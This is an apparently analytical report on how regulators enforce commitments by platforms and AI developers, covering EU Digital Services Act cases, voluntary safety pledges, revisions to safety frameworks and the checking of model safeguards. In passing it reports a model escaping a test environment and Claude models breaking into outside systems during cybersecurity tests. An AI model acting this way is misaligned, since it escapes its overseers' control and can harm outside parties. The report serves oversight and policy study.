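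Most of the points AliExpress settled concerned transparency and procedure, while the part of its case about risk ended mainly in a fine. The AI Office could not split a case about a model in quite this way, because Article 93(3) of the AI Act covers only systemic risks.

### The plans that follow a fine

Under Article 75 of the DSA, a company proposes an action plan after certain formal findings. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, has one month to give its opinion on the plan. The Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough and to set a deadline for carrying it out. If the company does not comply, it may face periodic penalties.

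X's plan covered its advertising library and researchers' access to public data. X promised better search features, faster responses, quicker screening of researchers and free access to data. The Board found these changes partially adequate but considered the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission clarified several points and still accepted the plan, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). An outside auditor will assess the changes, and X must follow any recommendations from the audit.

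X therefore wrote the first draft of its own obligations, as companies that settle do, and the Commission accepted terms that its advisers on the Board thought too weak. A fine evidently does not guarantee a strong remedy. But X also paid €120 million, other platforms got a decision on what the law requires, and the Board's disagreement is public. Neither the DSA nor Article 93(3) requires an outside opinion like the Board's when a company offers commitments.

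Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the EU accepted a plan from Temu, another Chinese-owned marketplace, in October 2026, five months after fining it. The fine was for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products.

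Temu objected that the fine concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. An AI developer could say the same about almost any formal finding, since it would usually have replaced the model by then. The action plan partly answers this objection because, although the finding deals with old conduct, the company designs the remedy months later for the product it is then running.

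The consortium that studied competition remedies recommended much the same sequence for complex cases, with the ruling before the remedy. Articles 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not provide for an action plan after a fine. The Commission could fine a model provider and then request measures, but this would take two separate powers, and no outside board would have to review the result.

A better risk assessment does not necessarily reduce the risk. Apparently in November 2026, only weeks after accepting the plan, the European Commission preliminarily found that Temu had also failed to take effective measures against illegal products. It announced this in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

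### Two clicks instead of 11 to 20

Meta's commitments of 30 November 2026 are the most precise so far. They apply to Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has four months to implement them, which gives it until the end of March 2027. As EUbusiness lists them, Meta will:

- let users reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20
- remove unnecessary requirements, and fill in details such as the user's name and the web address of the post for people who are signed in
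- let users choose a common category, such as fraud or illegal goods, instead of writing a legal explanation
- separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks Meta's own rules
- remove manipulative wording, such as prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting
- give users who appeal against a moderation decision a text box and let them attach up to three files

The Commission also closed two other parts of the investigation that day because the conditions for continuing were not met. Meta had faced a possible fine of more than €12 billion, according to *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* (Kitson, 2026). That is the legal maximum, but the three actual fines total €870 million.

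Anyone with an account can count clicks without access to Meta's records, and two people who test the same version of the app should get the same count. The count depends only on what Meta does. The number of scams on Facebook also depends on scammers, who change their methods when a safeguard starts to work, so it could rise even if Meta had done everything reasonable to reduce it.

AliExpress's promise on the same duty was vaguer. It agreed to provide a "clearly labelled and dedicated button" for reporting content, which leaves room for argument about what is clear. It also promised users "a user-friendly option" for controlling personalised recommendations. Chapman, who works on technology policy at Georgetown University, complained that this set no objective goal, and wanted measurable benchmarks and outside verification. Jahangir reports that the Commission later found the same faults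 in the commitments. That would be odd, since the Commission had accepted them and they included an independent monitoring trustee.

Even a breach of a precise promise can go unnoticed, because large platforms often show different versions of an app to different users. A test on one phone could miss a version in which reporting still takes 11 clicks. To avoid a failure like the one with Microsoft's browser choice screen, Meta or the Commission would have to test the reporting tool in each version, and again after major updates.

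A commitment can also be easy to check and still achieve little. If Meta kept reporting to two clicks but ignored most of the reports, users would be no safer. The text box for appeals helps only if somebody reads what users write in it. The commitments cover how users report content and appeal decisions, but the Commission is more concerned about what happens to users.

Three days after accepting these commitments, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements, which had been shown billions of times in the EU (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk reports. The Commission could still fine Meta over these advertisements even if Meta kept every commitment it made on 30 November.

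The Commission suggested several remedies, including verifying advertisers' identities, exchanging warnings with banks and training human reviewers better. Most of these are fairly easy to check individually. But confirming that all of them were carried out would not show that users saw fewer scams, since scammers might pass the identity check with stolen documents.

To find out whether a risk has fallen, someone has to measure the harm itself. In the Temu case, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. The failure rate was so high that this was strong evidence, but a modest improvement would be much harder to confirm. If testers found 20 unsafe toys out of 100 one year and 15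 out of another 100 the next, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A developer's promise to let outside experts test every model before release resembles the two-click promise, because it is easy to check whether the experts got access. A promise that the model will not help users carry out cyberattacks resembles the duty on scams. An offer under Article 93(3) has to reduce a systemic risk, but it could consist of steps that are easy to check. The AI Office would then have to judge whether those steps are enough.

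### An open invitation to settle

The Commission has shown that it would like to settle cases about risk too. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the harm from features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The following month Meta agreed to pay almost $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit by most US states over similar features, and accepted limits on how teenagers use its platforms there.

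The Local (2026) reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, then said "the ball is in Meta's court" and that the company should offer commitments in the EU as well. The American settlement helps the Commission because Meta can hardly argue that restrictions it has accepted in the United States are impossible in Europe. But the public invitation may lead Meta to believe that the Commission would prefer a deal to a long case, and Meta could then offer less. In early December the case was still open.

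### Have companies kept their promises?

Compliance is easiest to judge for TikTok Lite, because it depends only on whether the rewards programme is available in Europe. There is little evidence about the other commitments. The Commission's list of enforcement actions shows no fines for broken commitments and no reopened cases up to 6 November 2026, which could mean that companies are complying or that nobody has noticed a breach. Meta's deadline has not yet passed.

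AliExpress has the most detailed monitoring. An internal team must assess the commitments throughout their five-year term, and the independent trustee had to report to the Commission in November 2025 and again after the first and second years. The list has no entry for a trustee's report so far. After the second year, the trustee has to report only if something unusual happens, so the website could change considerably over the remaining three years without a scheduled outside check.

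In *Consumers welcome Commission action on AliExpress* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC urged the Commission to monitor whether AliExpress respected the commitments. The Dutch consumer and competition authority, the ACM, later said that the company had taken no appropriate measures after the preliminary findings. AliExpress says it has made "significant, proactive enhancements". The ACM's and AliExpress's statements concern the part of the case that ended in a fine, so neither shows whether AliExpress kept its commitments.

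The evidence after formal findings is no better yet. X has until January 2027 to carry out its plan, and the audit comes after that. AliExpress had to submit its plan by 20 October 2026, so a decision on it should come around 20 December if everyone keeps to the timetable.

### Grok

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's recommendation systems and Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. Users had been asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children appeared on X as a result.

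X had published three annual risk reports by then, and none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle, who has studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, argues that the chatbot is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X might reply that Grok is also a separate product with its own users.

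The Commission had not issued preliminary findings by 6 November, more than nine months after it opened the investigation. That is not slow for a DSA case, since X waited about seven months for preliminary findings in its first case and Meta waited almost 18. But it is a long time for an AI product, and the Commission may rule on a version of Grok that X no longer offers.

X could offer to block the editing of photographs of real people. Testers could check the block in an afternoon, and it would protect people sooner than a long case would. But other platforms also have built-in chatbots, and a commitment from X would not establish whether the DSA requires those platforms to assess the risks. Vergnolle wants the Commission to clarify this point, and only a formal finding could do so with any authority.

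An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect in early December 2026. A commitment from X to prevent that use is now less valuable, because the ban already requires it. It is still unresolved whether X had to include Grok in its earlier risk reports.

### ChatGPT joins the list

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings OpenAI under the Commission's DSA powers. ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has four months to comply, until about the end of December. It will have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks every year, including risks to minors, mental wellbeing, elections and public security.

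The AI Act's penalty for breaking a commitment on a model is uncertain, and ChatGPT's designation under the DSA could partly make up for that. If OpenAI made a commitment about ChatGPT under the DSA, the Commission would clearly be able to fine it for a breach and would have to publish the decision. OpenAI may therefore prefer to negotiate under the AI Act.

But the DSA applies to ChatGPT as a service and does not directly cover the same model inside another company's software. It would also do little if a model escaped from a test environment before release, as happened at OpenAI in July. No other AI chatbot was on the Commission's list in November, so Anthropic, for example, could make such promises only under the AI Act.

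OpenAI's main new duty is to assess and reduce risk. Of the three DSA fines so far, the two largest were for failing to do so. If the Commission treats ChatGPT as it treated AliExpress, it may settle the points that are easy to check and insist on a formal finding for the rest. The first fine came 27 months after the duties began to apply to the largest platforms. At that pace, the first one for ChatGPT would come in early 2029.

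## What AI developers have done with promises already made

By the end of 2024, AI companies could show publicly that they had done about half of what they had promised the White House. Anthropic has since dropped one of the industry's best-known pledges, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and it was free to do so. Promises that companies negotiated with an authority are harder to abandon, but they are narrower, and there is little evidence yet on whether companies keep them. Formal findings can fail too. For example, a court annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI.

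| Promise | Who checks | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No official body | Criticism |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No official body | Criticism |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Mainly the company, and for Anthropic some outside reviewers | Criticism, and in California a fine if the law covers the promise |
| OpenAI's undertakings to California and Delaware, 2025 | The two attorneys general | A court case, with no fixed penalty |
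| X's undertaking on Grok, 2024 | The Irish data protection regulator | Punishment for contempt of court |
| DeepSeek's commitments in Italy, 2026 | The Italian competition authority | A fine of up to €10 million |

### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what their models can do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

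*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scores all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed, by the end of 2024, that it met the indicator. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%.

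Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.) They did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with 92.2%, partly because companies that don't make audio or image models automatically got full marks.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

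Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 75.6% of the time. Two people answering at random, with the same share of yes answers as the final scores, would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. A regulator that tried to fine companies based on the same wording would therefore spend much of its time arguing about what the words mean.

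The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they have commercial reasons to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework had to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

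Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs around the deadline. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether it has crossed them, and can rewrite the framework, including the thresholds.

The table lists the main changes that the three companies have made.

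| Date | Company | Clause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Time between rounds of testing | Loosened from three months to six |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Security and deceptive models | Tightened: recommended a security level for each threshold and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Danger thresholds | Tightened: added one for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes |
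| April 2025 | OpenAI | Release of high-risk models | Loosened: allowed with sufficient safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion | Dropped from the framework and left to the terms of use |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Rivals | Loosened: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Protection against insiders | Loosened: no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
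| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Manipulation and internal use | Tightened: added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to large internal deployments |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pausing | Dropped |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Public reporting | Tightened: added regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Outside review | Tightened: the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request reviews and must approve the reviewers |

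The rows are not equally important. Gaining the right to approve a reviewer does not make up for losing a promise to stop training. Companies also describe their own changes favourably. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for reducing risk, while Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing models it judged high risk, although it had previously ruled out releasing any above medium risk.

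Fortune's comparison somewhat overstates the change. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI graded the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas under the 2025 version it grades what the model could do without them. A model that counts as high risk under the new rules might have counted as medium under the old ones. The clause on rivals more clearly loosens the rules, because it lets OpenAI lower its standard in response to another company's decision.

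According to Firstpost, Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons for dropping the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also makes the company's adoption of some measures depend on what other developers do. A commitment decision against one developer would meet the same objection, since it would bind that company but not its rivals.

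### Breaking a pledge and rewriting it

Companies can fail to keep a pledge in two ways, and Anthropic has done both. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes in its history of the policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tests of autonomy that the policy specified with others, without first changing the policy.
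- It left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- In one area, it did not design the tests to provide the safety margin that the policy required.

These are cases of non-compliance because Anthropic did not fully follow rules that were in force, though it judged the risk minimal in every case. Outsiders could hardly have discovered most of the shortfalls, which involved tests inside the company, so they are known mainly because Anthropic chose to publish them. A company that reports no shortfalls may just have looked less carefully for them.

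Anthropic responded to the late tests by doubling the permitted interval between tests, arguing that rushing makes them worse. That may well be right, but under a commitment decision Anthropic would have had to ask the regulator first.

Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company to stop training more powerful models temporarily if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic removed this requirement openly, in a new version of a policy it had always said it would revise, so it broke no rule in force. It later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

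The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers still consider this a broken commitment. Critics argue that if the pause had always depended on other companies doing the same, the earlier versions of the policy should have said so. Their complaint is reasonable. People rely on a pledge when they make decisions, such as employees choosing where to work or officials judging whether a law is urgent, and a lawful revision can let them down as much as a breach.

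It also matters whether a company changes a rule before or after learning that the rule will affect it. Anthropic narrowed the insider protections in its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The company called the revision minor, and few organisations can reliably stop a sophisticated insider. But a regulator would have wanted to know why the standard changed just before it first applied.

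In August 2026, OpenAI found that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching thresholds it had only imagined then. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

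This is probably the best evidence that a pledge can change conduct, since OpenAI applied its most serious category to its own product and delayed commercially valuable work. The framework may not be the only reason, because the break-in at Hugging Face weeks earlier had put the company under pressure to respond. OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to that incident.

California has since made some of these promises enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still revise its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

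In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet the California law and the EU's Code of Practice. The original Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. By keeping the two documents apart, OpenAI can probably change or drop those extra practices without risking a fine.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

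OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to free its commercial business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan. After more than a year of review, they agreed not to object in return for promises from OpenAI.

The main commitments concern who makes decisions about safety. OpenAI's nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), a committee of the nonprofit's board can order safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can therefore still block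 a model if OpenAI loosens its Preparedness Framework.

Promises of this kind should stay relevant longer than promises about a particular filter or test, because they apply to whatever OpenAI builds next. But they do not require the committee to make any particular decision. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

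The California Attorney General (2025) set out the monitoring of OpenAI in a signed memorandum. Senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and the state can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI must also give notice before materially changing the safety committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require notice of changes to the Preparedness Framework.

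The memorandum differs greatly from a pledge because disputes go to a court in San Francisco and neither side can end the agreement alone. But it sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy, and terms such as the promise to "continue to undertake measures" to protect teenagers would be hard to enforce.

The two states had unusual bargaining power because OpenAI wanted to complete the restructuring and every month of delay hurt the company. A regulator investigating a model already on sale usually has little bargaining power. The AI Office would be closer to the states' position if it could negotiate before a release.

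The campaign group Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It called the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. So the negotiations clearly changed the company's structure, but their effect on its models is much less clear. Axios attributes the training pauses of August 2026 to OpenAI without mentioning the safety committee, which may or may not have played a part.

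One promise was that within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not also sit on the company's board. Anyone can check this by comparing the two lists of directors, but two independent directors will not necessarily be willing to stop a profitable release.

### X and the data used to train Grok

From 7 May 2024, X used Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, asked X to stop. In August it went to the Irish High Court, using an urgent power for the first time. X agreed to a temporary suspension. On 4 September it made the undertaking permanent and the case ended, less than a month after reaching the court. X denied throughout that it had broken the law.

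According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), X undertook to delete, and not to process, only the data it had collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024. That left open whether it could train Grok on posts collected later. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* described the promise more broadly, as a permanent end to training on those posts.

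The main public evidence that X complied is its lawyer's statement to the court that the company had already deleted the data. A breach would be contempt of court, which a judge can punish more quickly than a regulator can build a new case. But the reported terms do not mention models already trained on the posts. The judge had remarked in August that X seemed to be using the data to train Grok, and deleting the data does not remove what a model has learned from it.

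The settlement set no precedent because it decided nothing about the law. To make up for this, the Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, for a general opinion on using personal data to train AI on the day the case ended. The Board issued the opinion in December, about 15 weeks later, which gave other companies some guidance. However, the opinion leaves much to be judged case by case, and it does not say whether X acted legally.

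In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. It does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, more than 19 months later, whereas the undertaking stopped the use of one set of data within weeks.

A similar problem arose with X's AI agent, Grok Bot. In November 2026 the Irish regulator asked X to stop training models on information the agent had gathered about other people, and X confirmed that it had done so, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). X had not broken its 2024 undertaking, which covered only three months of posts and did not protect people from other ways of collecting their data.

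On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages that users' agents could read. It did not name the companies or publish the exact promises, so outsiders cannot check them. But it stated plainly that such training breaks the GDPR, so other companies know what to expect from the regulator, although no court has ruled on the question.

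The Data Protection Commission calls this kind of work "supervision" and distinguishes it from formal inquiries. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) explains that companies take part voluntarily and that officials try to influence a product's design before it uses anyone's data. When this works, it is the fastest approach because there is no harm to undo.

The Irish regulator's formal fines have been much slower to take effect. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and that companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half of 1%. Companies don't have to pay a fine until a court confirms it. An Irish fine is therefore a weaker threat than its size suggests, which may also lead companies to offer less when they negotiate.

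### DeepSeek's warnings in Italy

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users that its chatbot can invent false information (hallucination). The AGCM accepted binding commitments and announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026).

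DeepSeek promised to show a permanent notice in Italian below the box where users type, telling them to check the answers. It also agreed to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations, Reuters reported in April. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, reports that DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its commitments. The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* instead mentions a period of 120 days before possible fines.

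Anyone who opens the chatbot in Italy can check the notice. The promise to invest is much harder to assess, because DeepSeek could spend a great deal and still have a model that produces made-up facts. Even a fall in the error rate might come from a new model that DeepSeek would have built anyway. Little public evidence so far shows whether DeepSeek has kept either promise.

The notice could also lose its effect without any breach. It appears on DeepSeek's own website and app, but other companies can offer DeepSeek's models without the notice because DeepSeek publishes the weights. Users may stop noticing a sentence they see every day.

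By the end of April 2026, the French company Mistral and the Turkish company behind the chatbot Nova AI had accepted similar obligations. The AGCM closed all three cases without finding an infringement. The Next Web calls the result a concrete benchmark for what counts as an adequate warning. If so, the three settlements serve partly as a precedent, but they bind only the companies that were investigated, and another chatbot provider could still argue that the law requires less.

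### Italy's fine on OpenAI

In December 2024 another Italian authority, the Garante, which enforces data protection law, issued a formal finding against OpenAI and announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also ordered a public awareness campaign.

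The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI; it did not clear the company. This was apparently because OpenAI had set up a European base in Ireland during the investigation, which made the Irish regulator responsible. Three years after the case began, there was no fine and no ruling on whether the training had been lawful.

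Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe on generative AI. One case is weak evidence about formal findings in general. This problem should also not recur under the AI Act, which puts the Commission in sole charge of general-purpose models. But the case shows that a formal finding can take longer than a settlement and still leave the main question open.

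The Garante's emergency order against ChatGPT in March 2023 had more effect than the fine that followed, which changed very little. After the order, OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, having added privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The Commission's interim order against Meta in 2026 also changed a product within a month.

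### How far the record on pledges applies to binding commitments

A company bound by a commitment decision cannot rewrite it alone, so it could not drop a commitment the way Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It would have to ask the Commission to change the text, or break the commitment and risk a penalty, although that penalty is uncertain for commitments about models under the AI Act.

Companies often make voluntary pledges to do things they already do or want to do, which makes compliance easy. When they offer binding commitments to avoid a formal finding, they may have less desire to keep them and more reason to look for gaps. The scores for the White House commitments could therefore overstate how well companies would keep binding ones, even though binding ones carry penalties.

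Companies also word their promises more narrowly when those promises can be enforced. They promised the White House that they would advance privacy in general, but faced no consequences if they failed to do so. X promised an Irish court only that it would delete and stop processing three months of data. If the Commission asked a developer to turn its safety framework into binding commitments, the developer's lawyers would probably remove or narrow the boldest clauses first. Compliance might then rise only because the company had promised less.

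Voluntary commitments raise the same practical difficulties as legally binding ones. Anthropic wrote its own policy and had complete access to its models, yet within a year it found that some terms were ambiguous and that its tests could not reliably measure a required safety margin. An outside trustee would have faced the same problems with less information. METR, which evaluates AI models, also found weaknesses in Anthropic's more recent risk report.

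Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the ninth version in less than three years and the fifth in less than five months. Many of the changes were small clarifications, but if a commitment decision had reproduced the policy, each change would have required an amendment or an agreed reading. A company and a regulator could avoid some of this work by putting the aim and reporting duties in the binding text and the choice of tests in an annex that the regulator can approve quickly.

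## Whether compliance can be measured as models change

A supervisor can check fairly easily whether a developer gave outsiders access to a model or ran a promised test before release. It is harder to check whether a safeguard works everywhere people use the model. It is harder still to show that a risk stays below a set limit, because the measurement has to start again with each new version. A supervisor usually learns the least about how dangerous a model is from the promises that are easiest to check.

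Most of what a frontier developer might offer falls into one of four types.

| Type of commitment | Example | What counts as a breach | Who could detect it | Which model change would empty it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving access or information | Outside experts can test each new model before release | Access is late, incomplete or refused, or the information is false | The experts themselves; for unreported incidents, often only the company | The company keeps its most capable model for internal use and never releases it |
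| Following a process before release | The company runs a fixed list of tests and a named executive approves the results | The company releases a model without completing a step | A trustee who can see dated internal records | The model becomes too capable for the tests to measure |
| Keeping a safeguard in place | A filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons | The filter is off or weaker on any route the promise covers | Outside testers for public products; only staff or inspectors for internal routes | A new product bypasses the filter, or a new model words its answers in ways the filter misses |
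| Keeping a measured risk below a limit | The filter fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests | The failure rate is above the limit under the agreed method | A tester who can run enough tests and judge the answers | The model gains a dangerous ability that the tests do not cover |

### Access and information

Testers know at once if a developer refuses them access, but deciding whether the access was good enough takes judgement. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let the evaluator METR (2026) use the model for 10 business days. METR could see the model's reasoning and ran a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

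A promise to "let outside experts assess each model before release" would cover this fairly light check as well as a much deeper one. A useful commitment would specify how long the experts have, what they may see and who controls the published version.

Deeper access is possible. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but a commitment decision could make a similar arrangement compulsory for a less willing developer.

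In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern for both safety and business. Redactions would do less harm if the AI Office received the full version, but independent researchers would still be unable to check the reasoning.

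Promises to report incidents have a different weakness, because a company can report only what it has found. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

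A promise to report every incident within 15 days of discovering it would still have allowed a delay of seven months, so the commitment would also have to cover how the company looks for incidents. One encouraging detail is that having to prepare records for an outsider led the company to find its own mistake.

### Steps before release

A trustee with access to dated records can usually tell whether a developer ran its tests before a release. A bigger problem is whether the tests still measure anything. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, because it did not have enough hard tasks (METR, 2026). METR still judged, partly from other evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

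In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are "getting harder to measure". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's clearest internal evaluations no longer register improvements.

If a commitment listed those 38 tasks, a developer could run all of them before every release, comply and learn almost nothing. The commitment could instead require tests that the model sometimes fails. For example, if a model solved more than 90% of the tasks, the developer would have to replace the easiest ones before its next release.

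A commitment to test models "before release" can also miss models that are used only internally. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers one such model, called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it, so such a commitment would not have applied, and the company had not put it through the full set of pre-release tests. A model that only employees use can still cause harm outside the company, as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests showed.

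### Safeguards that must stay on

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged requests.

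An outside tester who sent dangerous requests to the public version of Claude every month would have reported for eleven months that the filter worked, even though it was failing for some users. Microsoft's dropped choice screen also went unnoticed because it affected only some users. To catch a fault like this, the company would have to list every way anyone can reach the model, and a trustee would have to test each one.

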